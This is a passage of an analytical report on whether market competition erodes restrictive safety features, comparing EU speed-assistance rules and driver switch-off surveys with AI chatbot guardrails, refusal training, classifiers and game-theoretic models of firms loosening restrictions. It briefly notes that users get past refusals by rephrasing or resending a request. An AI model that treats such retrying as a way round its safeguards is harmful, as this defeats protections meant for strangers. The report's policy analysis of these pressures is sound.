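# Whether market competition erodes restrictive safety features in AI products

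## What restrictive safety features are and how competition might erode them

A restrictive safety feature reduces harm by limiting or discouraging what the user can do with a product. For example, a car may resist speeding, and a chatbot may decline to help with a weapon. Because users notice these restrictions getting in their way, a company that weakens them may win customers from a stricter rival. Competition could therefore gradually erode the restrictions, even where every company would rather keep them.

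Most safety equipment does not restrict the driver. An airbag, for example, stays folded away until a crash. The EU's general vehicle-safety law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), requires carmakers to fit both kinds of equipment. Its requirements include an enlarged zone on the car that lessens the injury when a pedestrian's head strikes it, and intelligent speed assistance (ISA), which detects the speed limit and warns the driver or keeps the car from exceeding it. A driver may never learn that the head-impact zone exists, but will notice ISA the first time they speed past a sign. The law requires an off switch for ISA but forbids one for the event data recorder, which stores crash data without restricting the driver.

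### How speed assistance works

According to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), which sets the technical rules for ISA, the most reliable systems determine the speed limit by combining a camera that observes road signs with satellite positioning and up-to-date digital maps. Warning ISA only alerts the driver. A light flashes on the dashboard, and a sound or a vibrating accelerator pedal follows if the speeding continues. The sound comes after six seconds if the car is just above the limit and after three seconds if it is 30% over. The Commission capped the sound at five seconds to limit annoyance. Limiting ISA starts to cut engine power within 1.5 seconds of the car passing the limit, until the speed settles at the limit or up to 5 km/h below it. The driver can still go faster by pressing the pedal harder.

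Pedals that push back against the foot could count as either type. EU rules class them as a warning. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, instead groups them with "active" systems in its draft *Intelligent Speed Assistance Test and Rating Protocol* (2026) because they make speeding physically harder. Results for "warning" systems can therefore cover systems that feel quite different to the driver.

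### How guardrails produce refusals

A guardrail is any training, filter or rule that keeps an AI product from producing certain outputs, and a refusal is a reply in which the model declines all or part of a request. Developers instill much of this behavior during training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, does so. The company used to train its models to answer requests they classified as safe and refuse those they classified as unsafe. For GPT-5, it instead gave each practice answer to a safety-related request a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and set the reward to *h* × *s*. An answer that clearly broke the company's policy earned nothing, however useful it was, and a safe but unhelpful one earned little. The model thus learned to help as far as the policy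 allowed and, where the policy allowed nothing, to decline with a reason and suggest alternatives.

Companies add further layers around the trained model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch for requests and outputs in restricted areas. When a classifier flags a biology request to the model Fable 5, the system passes the request to a less capable model, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). A developer can also write instructions into the system prompt, the text a model receives before the user's messages. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) gives examples ranging from a vague "Be safety-first when responding" to detailed rules on when to refuse and when to ask a clarifying question.

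*UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle both text and images, distinguishes system-level refusals, where the user gets an error message or no output, from model-level refusals, where the model declines in words. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) also describes partial refusals, where the model voices disapproval but then gives some help.

Some of these layers sit outside the model, so a company can change them without building a new model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products with the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations in those fields can apply for Mythos. If competition pushes a company to loosen a restriction, doing so may be technically easy.

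### When a restriction binds

A restriction binds when it stops or hinders something the user wants to do at that moment. ISA does not bind for drivers who are content to stay within the speed limit, but it would often bind for many others. In a 2024 telephone survey that IIHS cites, half of US drivers said they had exceeded a freeway limit by 15 mph in the past month, and 37% said they had exceeded the limit on a residential street by 10 mph.

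AI restrictions affect users less often and far less evenly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reports that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. But the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users, so biology students ran into the restriction constantly while programmers hardly noticed it. An update in August 2026 cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests, but requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. A low average trigger rate can therefore hide a small group of users with a strong reason to leave.

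Some safety features also restrict or annoy people who are doing nothing wrong. The European Commission requires an intelligent speed assistance (ISA) system to identify the speed limit correctly over at least 90% of a test route, so a car that meets the standard may still warn a driver who isn't speeding. Anthropic deliberately built a safety margin into its biology classifier, which therefore blocks some requests that are very likely harmless. Better engineering can remove this kind of annoyance without weakening the protection. When a feature restricts only what its designers meant it to, the only way to relieve the annoyance is to restrict less or to persuade the user to accept the restriction.

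### Three ways out

A user who meets a binding restriction can override it, switch it off or change supplier. Overriding means going past the restriction once while the feature stays on, as when a driver presses the accelerator harder to overtake. Limiting ISA then resumes when the speed drops back to the limit or a lower limit begins. Switching the feature off lasts for a period, such as the rest of the journey. ISA in new EU cars is default-on, meaning it comes back on each time the car starts, so a driver who dislikes it has to switch it off every time. Changing supplier removes the restriction from everything the user does with the new product. Migration is when many users change supplier in this way.

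Chatbot users also have ways around restrictions, but in a different mix from the driver's pedal and button. They can rephrase a refused request or simply send it again, since the same model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used that randomness to measure how refusals affect what users do next. For about half of the models with precise estimates, a refusal cut the chance of a further message by 3 to 17 percentage points, but one group of users stood out for persistently retrying. Switches that turn off the safety rules are rarer. Anthropic's closest equivalent is the application for Mythos, which is open only to organisations in two fields.

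Whether users switch off a restriction or leave the product also matters to the company. A driver who turns off intelligent speed assistance (ISA) has already paid for the car, so the carmaker loses business only if the irritation affects the driver's next purchase. A chatbot user who leaves may also cancel a subscription. An off switch can therefore reduce the commercial pressure to weaken a restriction, but using it removes the protection.

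### Who bears the harm

Users have a reason to value features that protect them. A car buyer can weigh an airbag's price against their own chance of injury, and a carmaker can advertise the airbag. Users have less reason to spend money or accept inconvenience for a feature that protects strangers. Those strangers are not part of the sale, so they cannot reward the company for its caution.

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of US residents about self-driving cars that would have to choose between killing their passengers and killing pedestrians. In one survey, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Participants wanted other people to own such cars but were less willing to buy one themselves. In a later survey, participants rated how likely they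 were to buy a car on a scale up to 100. The median was 19 for a car that would sacrifice them and a family member, and 50 for a car that would protect its passengers at all costs. Participants were also less willing to buy a car if the law required it to make such sacrifices, with a median likelihood of 21, against 59 for a car without that requirement. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that regulation might be necessary but could backfire if it delayed the spread of a technology that prevents crashes in other ways.

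The purchases in these surveys were hypothetical, since nobody could yet buy the cars, and the researchers warned that attitudes might change. The sacrifice was also extreme, whereas ISA slows and irritates drivers somewhat and a refusal leaves the user without an answer. The surveys are better evidence that people approve of a restriction for others but avoid it for themselves than of how strong that tendency is.

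ISA protects both drivers and other people, since a crash at speed can kill either. AI guardrails vary in whom they protect. Yuan and colleagues start from the concern that people may use models to harm themselves, others or society. A guardrail against help with self-harm protects the user, who may not welcome it at the time. The biology classifier mainly protects strangers from an attack that very few users would attempt, and nearly everyone it blocks by mistake is inconvenienced without seeing any benefit. If competition erodes restrictions at all, those that protect strangers should be more vulnerable.

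### The claim in four links

Writers on AI risk often describe a "race to the bottom". In the version that *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sets out, one company cuts its safety testing in order to release sooner, its competitors feel pressure to match it, and all of them end up investing less in safety than they would prefer while their relative positions stay much the same. Users need not notice any of this. With a restrictive feature the pressure has to pass through the users, which makes the claim narrower and easier to check. It has four links:

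1. The restriction annoys users. This fails if it seldom binds or if people accept it. More than 60% of US drivers in an IIHS survey said they would accept a system that warned them about speeding, and about half would accept one that slowed the car.
2. Annoyed users switch the feature off or leave. This fails if they grumble and put up with it, because the exit takes effort or because the rest of the product is good enough.
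3. Companies lose enough to loosen the restriction. This fails if the users who leave are few or unprofitable, or if a looser product would drive away other customers.
4. Rules fail to prevent the loosening. This link breaks if a regulator can hold every supplier to the same restriction. It holds if there is enough leakage, that is, use that moves to products a rule does not cover or does not reach in practice.

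Competition erodes the restriction only if all four conditions hold, but harm can rise before they all do. If most drivers switch ISA off, for example, road users lose its protection even though no carmaker has weakened the feature.

### Why compare AI with cars

Millions of people drive cars with the same well-defined restriction, intelligent speed assistance (ISA). The law requires carmakers to fit it, and there are measurements of what drivers do with it. AI still largely lacks all three of these: widespread use of a single restriction, a legal mandate and data on user behavior. The European Commission also requires carmakers to report how much driving is done with ISA switched off. But the car and AI markets differ in ways that limit what we can infer about AI from cars.

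Switching chatbots can take minutes, while replacing a car is slow and expensive. The European Commission's rules expect intelligent speed assistance to read speed limits reliably for at least 14 years after a car is made, and few owners would sell a car over a warning sound. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 US users of AI assistants and found that four in five had tried a second assistant and about 43% used different assistants for different tasks. Someone who uses several assistants can keep a favourite and take only the refused requests elsewhere, an option with no real equivalent for drivers. These figures show that users can switch easily, but not that refusals cause them to.

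AI users also face some friction when switching providers. Zou points out that conversation history, saved preferences and uploaded files accumulate with one provider and make leaving harder. Switching may be harder for businesses than for individuals. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) notes that a firm may invest in infrastructure specific to one model, which makes switching expensive.

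The restrictions also differ in scope. ISA, which is in every new car in the EU, concerns only speeding and applies the legal limit, which is the same for every make of car. A model's guardrails concern many acts, and each company writes its own policy. Yuan and colleagues tested their method on ChatGPT prompts about illicit wrongdoing, erotic content, hate speech and private data, among other topics. A user may resent one of these restrictions and welcome another, and a company can relax its rules on erotic content while it tightens those on biology. Because policies vary between companies, a user refused by one may find another that permits the same request.

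The car evidence is therefore most relevant to whether people tolerate a restriction and how they use an off switch. It is much less relevant to customers switching to other products, or to how a company responds when they can do so within hours.

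## When competition should weaken a restriction and when it should strengthen it

A company profits from dropping a restriction only if the users it gains are worth more than the users it loses plus the problems that a looser product causes. An example with invented numbers shows when this happens. It also helps in interpreting the published models, several of which address the slightly different question of how much companies spend on safety that no user objects to.

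### A worked example

Suppose two companies sell chatbots with the same restriction. Each has 100 users and earns 10 per user, for a total of 1,000. If one company drops the restriction, 10 of its rival's users join it because they want fewer refusals, and 4 of its own users move to the rival because they prefer the stricter product. The company without the restriction then has 106 users and its rival has 94. An unrestricted product also costs its maker *L* per user in expected liability, fines and lost reputation.

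A company gains by dropping the restriction first if 106 × (10 − *L*) is more than 1,000, which means that *L* must be below 60/106, or about 0.57. If the rival keeps its restriction, it earns 940 from its remaining 94 users. If it drops the restriction too, the two products are alike again, and each company has 100 users and earns 100 × (10 − *L*). The rival therefore gains by following if *L* is below 0.60.

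| *L* | Each earns if both keep the restriction | If only one drops it, that company earns | If only one drops it, the other earns | Each earns if both drop it | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1,000 | 1,007 | 940 | 950 | Both drop it |
| 0.58 | 1,000 | 998.5 | 940 | 942 | Either |
| 0.70 | 1,000 | 986 | 940 | 930 | Both keep it |

When *L* is 0.50, the first company gains 7 by loosening its restriction, and its rival then recovers 10 by doing the same. Both end up 50 worse off than before. Neither would restore its restriction alone, because the company that did so would fall to 940. When *L* is 0.58, two companies that have the restriction keep it, but two that have already dropped it don't restore it. When *L* is 0.70, both keep it, and companies that had dropped it would restore it.

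If we swap the 10 and the 4, more users dislike the loosening than welcome it. A company that drops the restriction ends up with 94 users and loses money even if *L* is zero. If neither company started with the restriction, the first to add it would grow to 106 users and the other would have to copy it, so competition would spread the restriction. An airbag probably belongs in this case, since buyers want the protection for themselves.

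In general, if each company has *N* users, earns *m* per user and would gain a net *n* users by loosening first, it loosens when *L* is below *nm*/(*N* + *n*), and its rival follows when *L* is below *nm*/*N*. With a net gain of 30 users instead of 6, the two thresholds would be 2.31 and 3.00. Companies would then loosen despite much higher expected costs, and either outcome would be stable over a wider range of *L*.

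Only 14 of the 200 users ever switch companies. The other 186 may feel strongly about the restriction, but their feelings do not affect either company's earnings as long as they stay. A survey of what the average user thinks of a restriction is therefore a poor guide to the commercial pressure on it.

*L* also covers only the harm the company pays for. Suppose each user of an unrestricted product causes harm worth 5 on average, nearly all of it to strangers. If each company pays for a tenth of this harm, *L* is 0.50 and both drop the restriction. If each pays for more than 12%, both keep it. Paying for only part of the harm can be enough to make companies keep a restriction, as long as few users are at stake.

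The example makes the simplifying assumptions that the restriction is all or nothing, the companies are identical, the total number of users is fixed, and users immediately notice any difference between the products. A later section covers the empirical question of how many users AI companies actually lose over refusals.

### When competition serves the user

Economists usually expect competition to improve products, because a company that offers poor quality risks losing customers to one that offers better. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) calls better quality one of competition's major benefits, citing Michael Spence's 1975 work, but the evidence it reviews is mixed. Car dealers and supermarkets keep more stock, which customers like, when they face more competition, but other studies of factories and retailers found the opposite.

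*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) applies a similar idea to AI. In one version of its model, several providers commit to rules for how their AI will converse, and a user picks the provider whose rules she expects to benefit her most. In equilibrium, she does about as well as she would with a single, perfectly aligned AI. This holds even if the providers don't share her goals, because they have to serve those goals for her to choose them.

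This guarantee covers only what the user herself wants. If she wants help with something that endangers other people, competition over quality rewards the provider that gives it, and so can weaken restrictions that protect strangers. Bennett and colleagues define quality as whatever raises a customer's willingness to pay, so breaking the law for a customer can count as good service.

### Emissions tests and lenient garages

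Bennett and colleagues studied a market where this happens. New York State licenses private garages to test cars' exhaust emissions. An owner whose car fails must get it repaired, so a strict garage restricts what its customers can do, mostly for the benefit of people who breathe the air. The state fixed the price of a test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages could not compete on price. They could still compete by illegally passing cars that should fail, which kept customers who might later pay for servicing and repairs. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

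The researchers analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010. On average, 93% of cars passed. Each additional facility within 0.2 miles was associated with a 0.07 percentage point higher pass rate, or 0.09 points after the researchers accounted for the area and the car's make, model, age and mileage. These increases are small, but they are larger relative to the 7% of cars that failed. The researchers estimated that with one more competitor, a garage passed one in every 100 cars that should have failed.

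A higher pass rate near other garages need not mean cheating, since garages in dense areas might simply test cars in better condition. Several further comparisons make that explanation unlikely:

- Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a city or a utility, had no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby.
- The effect appeared in cars from model years 1996 to 2000, whose tests were easier to manipulate, and almost vanished in newer ones.
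- Owners of luxury cars were less likely to switch garages, and competition had no clear effect on their pass rates.

New garages responded most strongly to competition. Each nearby competitor raised the pass rate by 0.07 points at an established garage and by about 0.29 points at one in its first year. New garages had few regular customers and could not attract more by charging less. New garages with no competitors nearby were slightly stricter than other garages.

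*Customer-Driven Misconduct* infers cheating from pass rates because the researchers could not observe it directly. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) estimates a much larger effect in Chile, where the government decides how many companies may test cars in each area. It uses more than 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old to compare the same companies before and after a competitor arrived. The new competitor raised existing companies' emissions pass rate from 90% to about 95%, roughly halving the share of cars that failed. Pass rates began to rise at least two quarters before the competitor opened, perhaps because companies wanted a reputation for easy passes by the time customers had a choice. Air pollution readings in areas with a new competitor rose by about 20%.

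Competition had the strongest effect where a single company had served the whole area. Barahona and colleagues think this explains the small figure for New York, where most garages already had competitors, so one more made little difference. They also found almost no effect when they applied the New York method to Santiago, which has many testing companies. A small response to extra competition can therefore mean that existing competition has already caused most of the harm.

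### How a market tips

Barahona and colleagues also built a model of two testing stations, and it is the closest published match to the worked example. Both stations charge the same capped price. A lenient station saves drivers the cost of repairs, which varies from car to car, but it may have a longer queue. The lenient station also bears a cost for each car it tests, equal to the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty. This cost corresponds to *L*.

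Suppose a test costs 1, expected repair bills range evenly from 0 to 1, and queueing with every driver in town would be as bad as paying another 1. If only one of the two stations were lenient, it would attract two-thirds of the drivers. Both stations cheat if cheating costs them less than 0.25 per car, and both are honest if it costs more than 0.33. Between those values, either outcome is stable. The formulas from the worked example give the same two thresholds, which are high because customers switch stations so readily.

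In this model, two identical stations never settle with one strict and the other lenient. Neither do the two chatbot companies, because the looser one would stay loose only if *L* were below 0.57, and the stricter one would stay strict only if *L* were above 0.60.

When both outcomes are stable, the companies' expectations of each other determine which one they reach. Barahona and colleagues assume that each company takes the less risky option, meaning the one that earns more if the other company is equally likely to keep or drop the restriction. Under that assumption, a chatbot company should drop the restriction if *L* is below about 0.58. Both companies would earn more if both kept it, but each risks being the only one to do so.

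As the number of stations grows, it becomes harder to keep them all honest, because a station that turns lenient can draw customers from many competitors. But once nearly every station is lenient, another station gains few customers by becoming lenient, so some may prefer to be honest and avoid the penalty. Strict and lenient stations can then coexist. By the same reasoning, a market with many AI suppliers could include both strict and loose products for a long time.

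Barahona and colleagues conclude that a single company should do all the testing in each area. Drivers could not then reward leniency, because they would have no other company to switch to. In the worked example, a lone company with all 200 users would likewise gain no users by loosening its restriction, unless some people who used no chatbot would sign up for a looser one, and it would still have to pay *L*.

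These effects may not be the same size in AI, for several reasons. Hardly any driver wants a stricter test for their own car, but some chatbot users may prefer a stricter product. The stations offered almost nothing besides a pass or a fail, at a fixed price. AI companies compete on price, ability and much else, so a user may accept a refusal because the product is better in other ways. On the other hand, the stations were breaking the law and risked their licences. An AI company that relaxes its own policy often breaks no law, which makes *L* smaller.

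Carmakers have behaved similarly. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study of emissions data collected outside the laboratory, where Volkswagen's cars could not detect that they were being tested. The study found a statistical link between fiercer competition and more cheating. It measured competition by each carmaker's market share and by the number of similar models available to buyers.

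### Thin profits and good intentions

Competition can also act through costs. *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (Shleifer, 2004) considers conduct such as child labour and corruption. If unethical behaviour cuts costs, competition lowers prices and business owners' incomes, and poorer owners are less willing to pay for ethical conduct. Shleifer expects competition to help in the long run, because it promotes growth and richer people will pay more for ethical behaviour.

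When loosening is a way to win customers, thin profits instead discourage it, because each extra user is worth less and so justifies less risk. If the two chatbot companies earned 5 per user instead of 10, the thresholds for *L* would fall to 0.28 and 0.30. Barahona and colleagues likewise find that a higher price for tests makes cheating harder to prevent. Guardrails can involve both effects, since classifiers cost money to run and refusals may drive users away. A price war could therefore tempt a company to save on its classifiers while making it less eager to win over users who dislike refusals.

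This calculation holds the number of users who switch fixed. Fiercer competition may also mean more users are ready to switch, which raises both thresholds, so the net effect could go either way.

Some companies may keep a restriction because they think it right. In the worked example, such a company acts as if its *L* were higher than it is. If *L* is 0.50 and one company refuses on principle to follow its rival in dropping the restriction, it earns 940 instead of 950, a loss of about 1%, which a profitable company could easily afford. Its own 94 users still have a restricted product, but the other 106 now have an unrestricted one. A company that cares only about the total harm may therefore wonder how much refusing achieves.

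*The Morality of Markets* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2023) disputes the general claim that competition erodes morality. It shows that intense competition need not crowd out the ethics of suppliers who judge actions by their consequences, and that competition does not alter the behaviour of profitable suppliers. The exceptions are highly ethical suppliers and non-profits, whose standards competition may lower. These exceptions could matter in AI if the strictest companies go furthest beyond what the market rewards.

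### Newcomers with less to lose

The worked example gives both companies the same *L*, but a famous company usually has more reputation to lose than a new one. If *L* is 0.80 for an established company and 0.20 for a newcomer of the same size, the newcomer drops the restriction and earns 1,039. The established company would earn 920 if it also dropped the restriction and 940 if it didn't, so it keeps the restriction even though competition moves 6 of its users to the newcomer's looser product.

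*Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) mathematically analyses competition between an established company and a newcomer. Each company trains a simple statistical model, using some data that teaches it to give the most useful answer and some that teaches it to give the safest one. The two answers differ, so more safety means less performance. Each company makes its model as useful as it can while keeping safety violations below the level that would damage its reputation. Jagadeesan and colleagues assume a lower limit for the established company because regulators and the public watch large companies more closely.

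They then calculate how much data the newcomer needs to outperform the established company. The amount is finite even if the established company has unlimited data, because the safety limit still holds down that company's performance. When the established company's data is limited, the amount the newcomer needs depends on how much the established company has. With figures typical of language models, if a small established company collects ten times as much data, the newcomer also needs ten times as much. In an intermediate range, the same tenfold increase means the newcomer needs only about 5.6 times as much, and beyond that range it needs no more.

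A newcomer's advantage shrinks quickly if it also has to meet a safety standard. When the established company has unlimited data, each halving of the difference between the two standards multiplies the data the newcomer needs by about 8 at first and by about 15 once the standards are closer. Rules that apply only to the largest developers could thus make it easier for competitors with looser standards to enter the market.

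*Safety vs. Performance* models something closer to a restriction than most formal work on AI safety does, because safety in its model makes the product less useful. But it measures success by performance alone, and no user prefers the safer product, so in terms of the worked example, nobody leaves when a company loosens its restriction. The model also ends when the newcomer catches up, so it doesn't cover whether the established company would then lower its standards. New York's garages fit the prediction about newcomers fairly well, since those in their first year responded most to competition.

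### Spending on safety is a different matter

In two other models, companies choose how much to invest in making AI safer. Both assume that a safer product earns more or costs less to run, and that no user leaves because of the added safety. The results apply to work such as testing an AI system for accidental bad advice, but have little bearing on refusing a request that a user wants to make.

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Nikita Tsoy considers one provider that sells access to an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it for customer service. Accidents cost the firms money. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training and then bargains with each firm over the price of access. Each firm can then add its own safety training before they all compete for customers. Tsoy assumes that safety training never makes the model less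 useful and leaves out catastrophic risks.

The competing firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from the others, and that business is a gain to the firm but not to the industry. The size of the effect depends on how similar the firms' products are. Under Tsoy's formulas, five firms with moderately similar products might aim for a safety level about 50% above the level that would maximise their joint profit. That isn't necessarily too much safety for society, because the comparison leaves out harm to consumers.

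The provider may spend too little on safety training, because the training helps every firm but bargaining gives the provider only part of the benefit. Even where safety has no drawbacks for users, more competition among the firms does not always increase it, since competition also lowers their profits and so makes avoiding accidents less valuable to them.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a similar chain, with one developer of a general model and one specialist firm that adapts it. It finds that a weak safety rule can make the product less safe than no rule would. In the simplest case, the product earns 1 for every unit of safety, and the two companies split this equally. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without a rule, each adds 0.25, giving the product a total safety of 0.50.

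Now suppose that the law requires a safety level of 0.49, but only from the specialist. The developer can stop investing, because the specialist will have to reach 0.49 alone or leave the market. The developer saves its whole cost of 0.0625 and loses only 0.005 in revenue. The specialist's profit falls from about 0.19 to almost nothing, and the product's safety falls slightly, from 0.50 to 0.49. A weaker rule can reduce safety further. By the same formulas, a minimum of 0.38 would lower it to 0.38.

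Tsoy does not find this effect, and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues using a simpler cost function and not modelling competition and bargaining directly. The formulas also suggest a more specific reason. In Laufer and colleagues' model, when there is no rule, the specialist adds a fixed amount of safety to whatever it receives. If the developer cuts back on safety, the final product is less safe and earns less, which discourages cutting back. A legal minimum removes that discouragement. Tsoy's firms instead raise the AI model's safety to a level that suits them, whatever the provider has done. A legal minimum below that level changes nothing, and a higher one makes the product safer unless it is so strict that firms give up the AI model or the provider leaves the market.

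It is an open question which description is more accurate, so the backfiring effect is best read as a warning about rules that cover only one company in a chain. Rules that cover both companies can help everyone. In the simple case above, if the law required 0.50 from the developer and 1.00 from the finished product, safety would double and each company's profit would rise from about 0.19 to 0.25. Each company would have liked to invest more if it could rely on the other to do the same.

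That last point does apply to restrictions that users dislike. When *L* is 0.50, the two chatbot companies each earn 950 without a rule and 1,000 under a rule that makes both keep the restriction. They could sensibly ask for such a rule while continuing to loosen their products as long as there isn't one. Leakage would reduce their gain from the rule.

### Races and the fear of falling behind

In another group of models, safety precautions slow a company down. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) describes companies racing to bring a new AI capability to market. A company that skips precautions moves faster but risks a disaster that would make it lose the prize. If the risk is high, all companies take precautions, and if it is low, none do. At intermediate risk levels, either pattern can be stable, as in the worked example.

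A regulator that is good at detecting unsafe work can move companies from the unsafe pattern to the safe one by slowing down those it catches, which has the same effect as a higher *L*. Bova and colleagues warn against paying private regulators only for the violations they catch. If regulators were good at their job, companies would behave well, and the regulators would then earn too little to justify the effort. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless they miss something they should have found.

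Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They paired participants recruited online and told each to act as a company developing a technology. Each round, both players chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further one. The player in front won 100 points, and tied players shared them. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose everything in a setback. The chance of this grew with the share of Unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

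These maximums greatly changed the expected payoff from choosing Unsafe. In a race of average length, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 points each in the 10% group but only about 7 in the 90% group. Even so, participants often chose Unsafe in every group.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, and neither held up. Participants were no more cautious when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and those who avoided risk in a separate gambling task did not play more safely. The researchers then looked for other patterns in the choices of 338 participants. When a player and their rival had both just chosen Safe, each step the player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. Players who were behind were correspondingly more likely to choose Unsafe.

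This evidence is weaker than the paper's title implies. The effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. The rival's last move was a better predictor. Among players who had just chosen Safe and were level in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The researchers found this pattern afterwards too, and they caution against treating it as causal.

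*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeated the race with advanced language models as the players and extended it to more than two companies. The models followed more extreme strategies than people had, which is a reason not to use them as stand-ins for human decision-makers.

The participants in the original experiment had no customers and risked setbacks only for themselves, so the experiment cannot show whether a company would drop a restriction to please its users. It is more relevant to the second company's decision in the worked example. If people who run companies respond to each other as these participants did, one company loosening a restriction may be enough to make a rival do the same, even when this does not benefit the rival.

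## How many drivers switch speed assistance off, and why

The models above assume that some users dislike a restriction enough to act on it. Drivers can turn ISA off, so it provides a way to check this assumption. The share who turn it off ranges from about one in ten to nearly half across surveys. Much of that variation comes from differences in the questions and respondents.

### What drivers told the surveys

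The consumer group Which? surveyed British car owners in January 2025. The road safety charity Brake asked British drivers a similar question in March 2025 and published the answers in *Vehicle safety technology*. *Observing user perception and usage of ADAS from a survey in Italy* (Carboni, Deflorio and colleagues, 2025) analyses an online survey of motoring-club members and other web users. ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) summarises a German Road Safety Council survey of truck drivers. For *ISA in the USA?* (2024), Reagan and Cicchino described an imaginary intelligent speed assistance (ISA) system to US drivers and asked whether they would use it.

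| Survey | Place and date | Who answered | Question or measure | Result for speed assistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which? | UK, January 2025 | 1,561 car owners | Users who turn it off at least some of the time | 46% |
| Brake | UK, March 2025 | 2,016 drivers | "Which safety features have you switched off?" | About 10% of all drivers |
| Carboni and colleagues | Italy, September 2023 | 8,166 of 9,078 respondents | Know the system and deliberately deactivate it | 12% |
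| ETSC | Germany, published March 2026 | More than 500 truck drivers | Drivers who turn it off | 16% |
| Reagan and Cicchino | US, March to June 2023 | 1,802 drivers | Agree that "I would keep this system turned on" | 61% for a warning, 48% for a pedal that pushes back, 45% for a limiter |

The two British figures seem to conflict because Brake's is a share of all drivers, and only 35% of them said their car had ISA. Among those who have it, the figure is about three in ten. In the Italian survey, more than 43% of respondents said their car had no ISA, and another 7% knew nothing about it. Excluding both groups roughly doubles the share who usually turned it off, to about a quarter. The Italian sample is also unusual, since 91% were male, the average age was 58, and half considered themselves experts on cars.

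Which? counts anyone who turns speed assistance off at least some of the time, so a driver who silences it only in roadworks counts the same as one who turns it off on every trip. In the German survey, 59% of the truck drivers turned off at least one assistance system, but only 19% did so frequently and 40% occasionally, according to Trans.info's *More than half of truck drivers disable driver assistance systems*. If British car owners split the same way, the 46% in the Which? survey would consist of about 15% who often turn speed assistance off and 31% who do so occasionally.

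Speed assistance can look less popular when surveys ask whether drivers use it rather than whether they switch it off. Wheels Within Wales reported that in a 2024 survey of 2,008 drivers for the charity IAM RoadSmart, dashboard speed warnings were the most frequently enabled driving aid, yet only 28% of drivers used them regularly. Some of the rest may have had cars without them.

Despite the low figure for trucks, many truck drivers switch off assistance systems. CV Show News' *Drivers are switching off useful safety systems* (2024) reports an Allianz survey which found that 54% of British truck and van drivers switch systems off, as do 47% to 54% in four other European countries. Which? found that 54% of car owners also switch off at least one of five features. German truck drivers most often turn off lane keeping, at 56%. ISA may activate less often on trucks because EU law has long required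 heavy trucks to have a separate device that limits them to 90 km/h, so they cannot go far over the limit on a motorway. The survey may also have counted drivers of older trucks without ISA, which would lower the 16%.

The age of the car matters too. Only 16% of the drivers in Brake's survey had a car less than two years old, so most had cars that predate July 2024, when the EU began to require ISA in every new car sold. Great Britain had not adopted that rule at the time, although most cars sold there use software designed for both markets. ISA comes back on at every start in an EU-compliant car, but a setting in an older car may stay where the driver left it. The surveys therefore mix people who changed a setting once, years ago, with people who change it every time they drive.

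The American respondents were judging a description of a system that they could set to step in at anything from the speed limit to 10 mph above it, and could turn off for any trip. The 39% who did not agree that they would keep a warning on include people who were neutral, so that figure does not predict how many would switch it off. The respondents also had no experience of the beeping, which might make them more or less tolerant of it. Reagan and Cicchino cite several earlier studies in which drivers rated ISA more favourably after using it.

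### Wanting the rule and turning off the system

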